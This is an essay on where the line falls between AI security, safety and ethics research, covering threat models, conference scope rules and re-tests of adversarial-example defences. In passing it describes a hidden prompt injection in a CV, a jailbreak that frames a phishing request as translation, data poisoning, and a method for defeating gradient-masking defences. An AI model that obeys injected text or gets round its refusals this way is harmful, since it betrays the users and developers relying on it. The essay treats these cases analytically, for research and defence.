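# Why AI security research is set apart from AI safety and ethics research, and where the line falls

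## Security, safety and ethics research on AI: the terms and the argument for a narrow scope

Several research communities, with different histories and methods, study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). AI security researchers study deliberate attacks, mainly on AI systems, and how to stop them. AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems, and many of them use "safety" only for unintended harm. AI ethics researchers study fairness, rights, accountability and the social effects of AI.

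The borders between these fields matter because institutions use them to decide what to accept. Some security conferences reject papers that name no attacker, some companies pay outsiders only for reports of certain kinds of flaw, and in 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Many such decisions rest on a rule that, in its strictest form, requires a piece of work to name an attacker and show a result that other people can test. Supporters think the rule keeps research rigorous. Critics answer that it leaves out serious harms that involve no attack, such as discrimination by an automated system.

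### Intent or direction: two ways to define security

Neither "security" nor "safety" has a settled meaning. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of what current tests require of AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as produce text), reports that both practitioners and researchers use the words loosely. It also notes that the same rule can fall under either heading, depending on the source of the risk. For example, "the agent must not delete files" is a safety rule if the worry is that the agent will delete them by mistake, and a security rule if the worry is that someone will trick it into deleting them.

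Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base their definitions on that difference in intent. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. A secure system withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. It keeps its confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (it keeps running).

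Their example comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so she adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could rewrite the message, compute a new checksum for it and send both on, and Bob's comparison would succeed. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key. Without the key, Eve cannot produce the right code for her altered message. Bob suffers the same harm from noise and from Eve, a wrong message, but only Eve can study the defence and work around it.

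Under this scheme, bias is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that protects its data from breaches but is still unsafe because of its embedded biases. Other researchers have begun to adopt the definitions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of risks from AI agents, uses both.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety work, which protects the world around a system from the system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They add that safety engineers can usually estimate how often a fault occurs and try to lower the average loss. Security engineers face an opponent who picks the worst case on purpose, so they try to lower the largest loss that an opponent can cause. A fault that would occur by chance once in a million uses may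 occur every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

The test of intent and the test of direction give the same result in most cases but differ on misuse, the use of a working AI system by a person to harm others. Someone who has a chatbot write disinformation acts with intent, so Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse under security. But the harm passes from the system to its surroundings, so under the test of direction it is a matter of safety. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the British government supported, also counted malicious use as a safety risk. Much of the later disagreement about what "AI security" covers stems from this difference between the tests.

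Funders have drawn the line too. Qi and colleagues point out that the US National Science Foundation ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems that put "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" outside its scope. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded defences against such attacks through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Only the Science Foundation made the exclusion explicit, but a researcher with a defence against attacks would have known to apply to DARPA. Such a split does little damage as long as enough people work on each side. For a time, too few worked on the security of medical devices. US regulators already had a risk framework for safety, but still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity, and Congress followed with legislation in 2022.

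### The broader view of safety, and the place of ethics

Other researchers want "safety" to cover much more than accidents. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted the risks in them into eight types. Noisy data and outliers had the most papers. Deliberate attacks were another type, and only two types had fewer papers. They conclude that AI safety continues the older safety engineering of aircraft and medicines, and that the field should have room for people with quite different motives.

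Their review gives only limited support to a broad definition. They oppose a different kind of narrowing, which equates AI safety with the risk of human extinction or comparable catastrophe. They closed their search on 1 November 2023, so the review covers little of the later work on language models. Their database search also required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, so a paper on discrimination that used none of these could have entered the review only through citations.

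In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue from a definition of the field rather than a count of papers. They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as clearly as it covers AI-assisted terrorism.

In practice, people who work on bias mostly belong to a separate community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes AI ethics research by its three main concerns, fairness, accountability and transparency, and by how it explains harm. When a system is harmful, safety researchers tend to look for an objective that its designers specified badly, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions around the system and the historical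 inequalities it reproduces, and ask whose values the objective served.

Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as a mixture. They found that 83.1% of collaborations between authors stayed within one community. They sorted the papers by keyword, which is a crude method. Only one of the twelve conferences has security in its name, so the figure measures the separation between safety and ethics and leaves open how separate security researchers are from either.

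### What a threat model contains

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains these parts for one kind of attack, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone deliberately alters to make a model get it wrong.

The attacker may want to cause any error or a specific one. For example, a criminal who writes malicious software wants a detector to classify it as harmless, not to flag harmless software as malicious.

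An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where they know everything about the model, to "black-box" access, where they can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. The principle still permits a small secret, such as a key, if it can be replaced easily after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

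Abilities need limits, because an attacker who can do anything always wins. With images the usual limit is a distance: the attacker may replace an image x by another image x′ only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, which can mean, for instance, that no pixel changes by more than ε. Once researchers fix that limit, robustness becomes a quantity:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over every x′ within the limit.

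Here f is the model, y is the right answer and L is the loss, which grows with the error. The formula takes the largest loss the attacker can cause on each image and averages over images. Nobody can try every permitted x′, so researchers approximate the maximum with the strongest attack they can devise. If that attack is too weak, they overestimate how well the defence works.

Threat models for AI agents rely more on description and less on mathematical notation. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), the attacker can be a user of the agent or a third party who controls something the agent reads, such as an email, a document or a web page. The third party uses prompt injection, planting text in that material so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Either attacker may want a breach, such as the theft of data, or may want the agent to use its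 permitted tools for a purpose that nobody authorised. The paper assumes that attackers know the agent's general purpose and its tools, but cannot change its configuration, the organisation's policies or the protective software. Its results therefore do not cover attacks by a disloyal administrator.

### Four situations

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind strategy paper, sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The adversary may be the user or the AI system, or there may be none. Applying the same question to the border of security research separates four situations: an attack on an AI system, a person using an AI system to attack people, harm with no attacker, and an attack by an AI system.

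In a hypothetical example, a company uses a language model to read CVs and rank applicants. One applicant hides a line of white text on the white background of her CV, telling the model to put her first, and the model does so. This is a prompt injection attack on an AI system. The threat model is complete because the attacker is an applicant who wants to be ranked first and can change only the one document she submits. Anyone can test whether the attack works by submitting the same CV with and without the hidden line.

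Next, an employee asks the same assistant to write two hundred friendly, fake job offers, each requesting a bank account number "for payroll". The assistant writes good letters, as the company bought it to do, and the victims are the people outside the company who answer them. The employee is attacking those people and using the AI system as a tool, without breaking into anything. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests and the employee finds a wording that gets past the refusal, the employee has attacked the system as well. Security researchers call such an input a jailbreak.

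In the last case, the assistant ranks women below men with the same qualifications. No applicant hid anything, no employee asked for this ranking, and the developer may not have known about it or wanted it. The ranking causes harm every working day, but there is no attacker to include in the threat model.

Real cases do not always fit into one category. Qi and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether users count as adversaries when they feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Shah and colleagues say that their own categories overlap and leave things out.

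The assistant could be the attacker only if it did on its own initiative what a human attacker would do, such as break into computers it has no permission to use. Definitions of security treat this case very differently. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes security as stopping malicious actors "other than the model itself", which excludes this case. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety because there is no outside attacker. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security to handle it, and would treat a model that may have harmful goals like an untrusted employee, monitoring what it does and restricting what it can access.

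### Five reasons for a narrow scope

Five arguments for a narrow scope together make a serious case. Most of the researchers whose work supplies these arguments were not trying to exclude anyone, and Lin et al. and Qi et al. both end by asking organisations to manage safety and security risks together.

An attack can refute a claimed defence. A scientific claim needs some possible experiment that would contradict it, and Carlini and colleagues observe that without a threat model a proposed defence is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Suppose a team claims only that its image classifier is robust. A critic can refute this by swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, which teaches nobody anything. Or the team can answer each new attack by saying it never meant attacks of that sort, so the claim can never be refuted. If the team instead claims that no change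 below a stated size will fool the classifier, a single altered picture within the limit refutes the claim, a picture outside the limit does not count, and nobody has to trust the team or the critic. By 2019 attackers had quickly overturned most published defences against adversarial examples. A supporter of the narrow scope can read that record as a sign of health, because in many other fields wrong claims last much longer.

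Reviewers can judge security research by asking whether the researchers stated what the attacker knows, and whether they designed new attacks against their own defence or only reran old ones with the default settings. A reviewer can answer these questions without having an opinion on social policy. Some engineers object to ethics research with what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, which is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague to act on when designing or training a model. If they are right, two competent reviewers could disagree about a paper that makes such calls and have no way to settle who has read it correctly.

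Security research can focus on discrete flaws that somebody can fix. Lin and colleagues break a security problem down into a valuable asset, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability that lets them. The vulnerability is useful to identify because it has a location and usually an owner, who can fix it and rerun the attack to see whether it still works. By contrast, the harms that Shah and colleagues call structural arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a developer can't deliver in a software update.

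Scarce money and attention should go to the gravest risks, and an intelligent adversary makes a risk graver. Accidents happen at their natural rate, whereas attackers look for a rare fault and exploit it repeatedly. Shah and colleagues limit their strategy to harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, because such harm is too great to wait for the first instance and learn from it. Of their four areas, they keep misuse and misalignment (an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent), both of which involve an adversary, and set aside mistakes and structural risks. Besides severity, they chose this scope because ordinary testing already deals well with mistakes, and because structural risks are much harder for a developer to address.

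Finally, a narrow scope keeps disputed values out of security research. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that what counts as harmful text varies with culture and personal conviction. Human raters also disagree about it. Qi and colleagues show how a security researcher can avoid the dispute, using the standard example of a jailbroken chatbot that explains how to build a bomb. Critics reply that the instructions are naive and would not work, so no one is in danger. From a security standpoint that hardly matters, because the attack broke the developer's guardrail, which is a failure whatever the guardrail protects today. The researcher can report the failure without deciding which texts are dangerous or whether the developer chose the right rule, so people who disagree about both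 can use the report.

### Harms that have no attacker

The main objection is that many important harms have no attacker, so a method built around attackers will not find them. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a 2023 report for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that security threat modelling is "not suited" to measuring the harms that AI systems themselves impose, because its purpose is to protect a system from its surroundings. She uses the standard vocabulary of safety engineering, in which a hazard is any condition that can lead to harm. A threat is one kind of hazard, something that can compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An engineer who starts from hazards can therefore include threats in the analysis, but starting from threats gives no way to reach the other hazards.

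One of Khlaaf's worked examples is a language model whose biased outputs harm some groups more than others. She rates the severity of this harm as "critical" and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten, as an engineer would rate a brake failure. The system in such an example may be doing what its makers specified, but Khlaaf argues that in safety engineering a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe, since harm can follow from the intent itself.

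She considers threat models useful within a larger safety assessment and does not want anyone to abandon them. Her alternative, a framework of hazards, covers biased models, but she admits that nobody can yet quantify the failures of machine-learning models as engineers do for industrial control systems. The framework therefore still lacks the figures that make such frameworks authoritative in other fields. The likelihoods in her table illustrate the method and do not come from measurements.

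A supporter of the narrow scope can fairly reply that nobody denies biased systems hurt people, and that security researchers leave that work to colleagues who know more about it. The strength of this reply depends on whether those colleagues have money, venues and an audience. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stress that the boundaries of a field decide who works with whom, which trends researchers take seriously and whom politicians consult as experts. A paper on discrimination that a security conference declines can go to a conference on fairness, but if a government's main technical institute on AI declines the subject, there may be no other institute to take it up.

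### An attacker and a testable result are separate conditions

Several of the five reasons support requiring testable results, meaning claims that someone else can check by a stated procedure and that could turn out false. They support requiring an attacker only if research with an attacker tends to be testable and research without one does not. But the two conditions are independent, and all four combinations of them occur.

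| | Others can test the result | Others can hardly test the result |
|---|---|---|
| **An attacker** | A change below a stated size makes an image classifier err | A jailbreak "succeeds" according to raters who disagree about what is harmful |
| **No attacker** | A hiring assistant ranks the same CV lower under a woman's name | A hiring assistant "entrenches inequality", with no stated measure |

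The jailbreak in the upper right corner is a common problem in attack research on language models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed set of answers, so anyone can see whether its answer is wrong. A language model can give endlessly many answers, including half-refusals and confident nonsense, and somebody has to decide which count as successful attacks. Researchers often use a second language model to decide, but Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing. If the judge is a company's product, the company may change it, and then no one can repeat the experiment.

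All this research involves an attacker, and much of it is hard to check. Another method of checking has now stopped working. With images, researchers could test an evaluation by giving the attacker unlimited freedom. The attack should then always succeed, so if it failed, something was wrong with the evaluation. In early 2025 Schwinn and colleagues reported that even unlimited attacks on language models failed without a good deal of manual effort, so a failed attack might mean a strong defence or just a poor attack.

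The opposite case is the audit study, which involves no attacker. It tests for discrimination by changing one personal trait in otherwise identical cases and comparing the outcomes. For example, an auditor sends the hiring assistant a thousand CVs twice, once under men's names and once under women's, and compares the ranks. The company can rerun the test with names it chooses, which could show the auditor's claim to be false.

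Researchers sometimes imagine an attacker only to measure reliability. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, as Carlini and colleagues calculate, so engineers who care about rare accidents may do better to search for the worst input as an attacker would. They recommend a threat model for this purpose too, although there is no real attacker. A paper that describes an attacker is therefore not necessarily about security. A rule that requires both an attacker and a testable result excludes the jailbreak study that nobody can repeat, as its supporters want, but it also excludes the audit of the hiring assistant, which involves no attacker but has evidence anyone can check.

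## Security conferences that require an attacker

Computer scientists give a paper published at a good conference about as much weight as a journal article. The chairs of each conference publish a call for papers that sets out its scope, and they can reject a paper outside that scope before reviewers assess it, which is called a desk rejection. These calls therefore have a large effect on what counts as AI security research.

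### An attack model as a suggestion

In 2017 Chang Liu, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues ran a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. In their *Call for Papers* they told authors to explain how their work related to security, "for instance by describing an attack model" (another name for a threat model). They also encouraged, but did not require, authors to make their results reproducible, for example by publishing code.

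The organisers had reason to be lenient, given the state of the field. They wrote that a science of security for machine learning was proving elusive. Attacks could come from many angles, and nobody could easily trace where a system's data came from, so it was hard to say which parts an attacker might reach. The field also lacked formal definitions of security that suited such systems. The organisers hoped to receive papers proposing better threat models, and a strict rule would have turned away some people still working out what a threat model should contain.

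They also invited strategic analyses of present and future misuse risks. These had to be clear and address a significant question, whereas technical papers had to be new and scientifically sound. An essay on which kinds of AI-assisted fraud deserve attention first could be accepted without an experiment. Nicholas Carlini, who argued for threat models with colleagues two years later, sat on the programme committee.

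### The USENIX Security rules for 2027

The USENIX Security Symposium is one of the main conferences on the security of computer systems, and its next edition takes place in Denver in August 2027. In the call, USENIX Security warns authors who study the security of machine learning to read a separate page of rules if they want to avoid a desk rejection. On that page, USENIX Security asks them for a threat model that states four things:

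- who the attackers are
- the threat surfaces, meaning the parts of the system that they can attack
- how general the attack is
- how practical the attack is

The USENIX list covers the attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities only implicitly, and adds two questions about the attack itself. These questions help reviewers spot attacks that work exactly as claimed but don't matter to anyone, a problem that a precise threat model doesn't solve.

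Papers on robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change, must also present an adversary who changes those inputs deliberately. Work that mainly makes a model cope better with noisy data is out of scope, as is work on spurious artifacts, which are coincidental patterns that a model has learned to rely on. Suppose one team finds that heavy rain makes a car's camera misread stop signs, and another finds that a vandal can cause the same error with a few stickers. Only the second team can submit its paper, even though the car fails to stop in both cases. Unlike rain, a vandal can study an improved camera and look for new stickers that fool it.

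USENIX Security interprets "attack" broadly. Its examples include jailbreaking a chatbot, which doesn't require breaking into a computer, as well as prompt injection and older techniques such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data that a model learns from.

A separate rule on checking results requires every submission, whether or not it involves machine learning, to include an appendix that tells reviewers where to find its code, data and models or explains why the authors can't share them. Authors who can make this material public must do so for their paper to be accepted. Access to the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will repeat the work. Authors choose whether to have a committee check that their material runs, and the 2027 edition no longer accepts replication papers.

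### Harassment and misinformation under another heading

USENIX Security requires the four-part threat model only for papers on the security or privacy of machine learning. The conference also accepts research on protecting users from online harms such as harassment, abuse and misinformation, under a topic called Human Aspects. A study of people who receive AI-written abuse could go to Human Aspects without that threat model.

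Papers on the earlier hypothetical employee, who uses a company's assistant to write two hundred fake job offers, could fall under three topics. A paper on how the employee gets around the assistant's refusals would belong under Security of ML. A paper on why people believe the offers, and what warning would help them, would belong under Human Aspects. A paper on an AI filter to catch the offers would go under the topic of the problem the filter solves. USENIX Security gives a similar example of a language model that detects phishing websites, which it assigns to web security.

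Even Human Aspects mostly deals with people who mean harm. Harassment involves an attacker, although the attacker targets a person and may not tamper with a computer. Misinformation is a partial exception, because many people who spread it believe it. All papers must also have a clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems. A study of a hiring assistant that ranks women below men would probably not qualify under either heading.

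### Rules at other conferences

ACM CCS, the Conference on Computer and Communications Security, has nearly the same rule. In the 2026 *Call for Papers*, the chairs require the same four parts, but authors can argue in a short statement that their paper needs no threat model. The chairs are stricter in other ways. They ask for a plausible threat model and experiments that match it, and they exclude collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes". One of the two programme chairs is Zhiqiang Lin, first author on *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the paper whose definitions put bias under safety.

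The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has no rule about threat models. Its 2026 call for papers listed four machine learning topics: new attacks, verification of security and privacy properties, data protection, and the integrity and availability of systems. It also listed online abuse and security for at-risk populations. Papers had to have a clear application to security or privacy, and the chairs could reject those without one before full review. The same condition applies to the 2027 symposium.

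ACM ASIACCS, an Asian conference in the same field as CCS, has an AI Security track for work on the security and privacy of AI systems. Its 2027 *Call for Papers* has no rule about threat models either, though the chairs discourage papers that are mainly about machine learning.

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is the exception. For the fourth conference, in 2026, the organisers invited papers on the "security, privacy, and fairness" of learning systems. They have included fairness since the first conference in 2023, when they listed it with accountability and transparency. Researchers can therefore submit work on discrimination that involves no attacker. But SaTML is small. Roytburg and Miller collected conference proceedings from 2020 to 2025 and found 130 papers from SaTML and 15,407 from NeurIPS.

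### Three invented submissions

Suppose jailbreak researchers find that four out of five chatbots will write a phishing email if the user presents the request as a translation exercise. The attacker is any customer, the threat surface is the chat window, and the trick takes a minute and works on models from several companies. The paper is in scope at USENIX Security. CCS would exclude it if the team tried three hundred wordings and simply listed the forty that succeeded. The paper has a better chance there if it explains why translation gets past the refusals and predicts which other requests will work, since others can use that pattern. Neither conference prescribes how to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as a successful attack, so the disagreement among raters described earlier could still affect the result.

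Another team audits a bank's loan model. It submits 10,000 applications twice, changing only the applicant's first name, and the model approves 61% of them under men's names and 54% under women's. The team publishes every application and decision. Because nobody attacked the model, the team can't name an attacker in the first line of a USENIX threat model, and the chairs would presumably reject the paper without review.

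In the last submission, the model again approves 61% of applications under men's names and 54% under women's. This time, an employee of the firm that supplies the bank's training data has altered one record in a hundred so that women appear to default more often than they do. The paper shows that the attack works on three kinds of model and requires only the employee's ordinary access. This is a standard case of data poisoning, and the paper is in scope because an adversary deliberately changes what the system does.

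| | Jailbreak study | Biased loan decisions | Loan decisions that an attacker has biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| ACM CCS | In scope if it finds a general pattern | Out of scope, unless the authors can justify having no threat model | In scope if the attacker is plausible |
| IEEE S&P | In scope | Probably out of scope | In scope |
| ACM ASIACCS | In scope | Probably out of scope | In scope |
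| IEEE SaTML | In scope | In scope | In scope |

The rule sorts papers by the cause of a harm and ignores its size, so it separates the two loan papers even though the women who apply for loans are equally badly off in both. A supporter can defend that, since the remedy depends on the cause. The bank can deal with the dishonest employee by checking its supplier's records against an independent copy. That check would not fix the bias at the audited bank, because the bias may come from an accurate record of its past lending.

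### Can reviewers judge these papers?

One argument for the narrow scope was that reviewers can judge security research without taking a position on social policy. This matters because ACM CCS tells authors that anyone on the programme committee may have to review their paper. A specialist in network protocols can check what the dishonest employee had access to and whether the experiment gave the employee anything more, but may not know how to judge whether a loan model is fair. Two common standards are equal approval rates for men and women, and equal approval rates for men and women who would repay. A model that meets one will often fail the other.

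The argument from competence is weaker against the loan audit. Its authors changed a name and compared the decisions, which a network specialist could check as easily as an attack. If they had compared the bank's real customers, who differ in income and debts as well as sex, reviewers would have needed to choose a standard of fairness. The argument therefore supports excluding some research on bias, but a rule that requires an attacker also excludes bias research that is easy to check.

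Reviewers also have to use their judgement on papers that do have an attacker. The calls for papers set no threshold for how many models an attack must work on to count as general, or for how much effort makes it impractical, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a data supplier's employee would take the risk. IEEE S&P publishes each accepted paper with a short statement of why the committee accepted it and what concerns it had, but outsiders can't see the reasoning behind rejections, including those on grounds of scope.

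Critics also object that authors will add an attacker just to get their papers accepted. The loan auditors could write a new introduction about a malicious manager who installs a biased model on purpose. The manager attacks through the bank's choice of software, and the method works with any model and costs nothing. This would supply all four parts of the threat model without changing any of the paper's results. Authors have a reason to try this because a paper that USENIX Security rejects in its first round can't enter the second.

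CCS requires experiments to match the threat model, which is a good defence against this. A reviewer can ask which result would have been different without the attacker. In the poisoning paper, it is the gap between men and women, which grows as the employee alters more records. The rewritten audit has no such result, so the manager makes no difference to its findings. USENIX Security asks about practicality, which may expose an absurd attacker, but its page on machine learning doesn't require experiments to match the threat model. The calls don't report how often authors add attackers in this way.

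Adding an attacker to a paper only to meet a conference's requirement could also do harm outside the conference. A bank that took the rewritten audit at face value might restrict who can install a model but keep turning down the same women.

### Where the excluded papers go

The obvious place for the loan audit is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). For 2027, FAccT invites audits of algorithms and work on bias from computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. It also invites work on attacks, listing red-teaming and "threat models and mitigations" among its topics. But it excludes work without "deep engagement with the social components" of computing and work on purely hypothetical concerns. The poisoning paper might be excluded if it covered only records and models, or if no supplier's staff were known to have carried out such an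 attack.

AIES, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, is another possible venue. It began in 2018 with 57 papers, when AI ethics was still a niche topic (AIES, *Proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2025). Its programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy (AIES, 2025), so it has people who can judge questions about fairness that a network specialist can't.

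Research on ethics also has outlets beyond these specialist conferences. Silva and Oduro (*Whose Safety?*, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,226 papers they identified as ethics research, 65.8% had appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences. This supports the reply that authors can publish elsewhere if a security conference turns them away.

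Some subjects depend much more on the specialist venues. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 139 appeared at three ethics conferences, FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO, which together published only 2.5% of all the papers. Silva and Oduro found only 63 safety papers at these conferences, out of 2,182. Researchers designed attacks in 21.4% of safety papers and 3.5% of ethics papers, and drew on audits in 0.4% of safety papers and 4.9% of ethics papers.

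Part of this division follows from the study's definitions, which place most work on social bias under ethics and attacks on language models under safety. The language models that labeled the papers also worked only from titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro found that their labels closely matched Roytburg and Miller's for ethics but not for safety, which Roytburg and Miller define more broadly.

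Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of those chains. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels over the same network, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people co-author papers with very many others.

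Roytburg and Miller's measure of distance is also hard to interpret. They found that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of researchers were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the field labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, perhaps because they work in small, scattered groups. About half of the authors with two or more papers (2,328 of 4,564) also had keywords from both fields somewhere in their work.

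Neither study can show that the rules of security conferences cause any of this separation. Both left out USENIX Security, CCS and IEEE S&P, and Roytburg and Miller also told the language model that filtered their papers not to count protection against traditional cybersecurity threats as AI safety. They still attribute part of the divide to separate conferences, and recommend joint tracks where panels drawn from both fields review the papers. Such a panel could judge both the poisoned records and the fairness of the loans, so much of the argument that reviewers aren't competent to assess work on bias would no longer apply.

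## Adversarial examples: whether a stated attacker makes results testable

Supporters of the narrow scope say that naming an attacker makes a claim testable. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model err, is a good test of this because its threat models are unusually exact and researchers have spent years trying to refute one another's results.

### Turning "robust" into a score

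To turn the earlier formula for robustness into a score, researchers judge each image by the worst change within the limit ε, and count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0:

worst-case error = E [ max 1(f(x′) ≠ y) ], where the maximum runs over every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so an image counts as an error if even one change within the limit is harmful. Worst-case accuracy is 1 minus this figure. If ε is zero, the attacker can't change anything, so the result is ordinary accuracy.

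Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly. For 700 of those, some change to the photograph within the limit would make the model mislabel it. For the other 250, no change within the limit would. The model's ordinary accuracy is 95% and its worst-case accuracy is 25%.

The two figures can differ so much because tiny changes add up. A much simpler model might add some of an image's 10,000 pixel values, subtract the rest, and label the image "cat" if the total is above zero. If a typical photograph's total is about 30 away from zero, an attacker who moves every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 100, which is enough to change the label. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and shifts the total by about 1, so a team that tested the model only with noise would think it almost perfect.

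Real image classifiers are more complicated, so attackers usually rely on the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. They take a small step in that direction, recalculate, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

This search can miss harmful changes. If an attack on the 1,000 photographs finds only 300 of the 700 harmful changes, the team will report a worst-case accuracy of 65% instead of 25%. The reported score is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attacker could find errors that this attack missed, but a defender needs a lower bound. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe such scores as bounds "in the wrong direction". They also note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. Some researchers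 get a true lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter an answer, but most rely on attacks.

### Re-tests of published defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (February 2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from papers accepted for that spring's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out defences that came with a mathematical proof. The developers of all nine claimed that their defence would hold against an attacker who knew everything about the model.

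Seven of the nine defences had the same flaw. They made the gradient useless, so the standard attack could not find the harmful changes, but those changes still existed. Some defences cleaned up each image before it reached the model, using a step that has no gradient. Since the cleaned image was almost the same as the original, the attackers ran the cleaning step as usual but calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Other defences altered each image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

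Athalye and colleagues used such methods to defeat six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh. Some developers had proposed combining their defence with a second method, but these figures are for the defence alone.

The two defences without the flaw did not hide the gradient. Both used adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the altered inputs until it classifies them correctly. The one by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its developers' claims.

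These results count as refutations because the attackers kept to the limits stated in each original paper. They also published their code. Including two other re-tests, Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that were weaker than first reported. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and others later did the same for language models, getting past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

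This is the best evidence that an attack can refute a claimed defence. When a paper states its attacker, a careful reader can even find a bad evaluation from the paper's own results, without a new experiment. If a defence seems to do better against an attacker who knows the whole model than against one who knows little, something is wrong with the test, because the first attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion.

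ICLR's reviewers had accepted seven papers that all stated what the attacker could do but whose evaluations depended on the same mistake. Outsiders could find the mistake quickly because the threat models were stated, but stating them had not stopped the original teams from making it. Testing can also refute a defence more easily than confirm it. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but confirming it requires showing that no attack can work, so a defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next.

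### Attackers with no reason to follow the rules

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that these claims were precise but argued that the attackers in them made little sense. They found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by only a small distance. Many of the papers justified this limit by suggesting that people must not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, but could not find a convincing example.

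The usual example was a stop sign that someone subtly alters so that a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker can also put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and against any model. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

Other examples had similar problems. People who write malicious software can rewrite all of it as long as it still does its job, rather than starting from a randomly chosen program and changing a few details. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to fool a copyright detector, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with obvious cropping.

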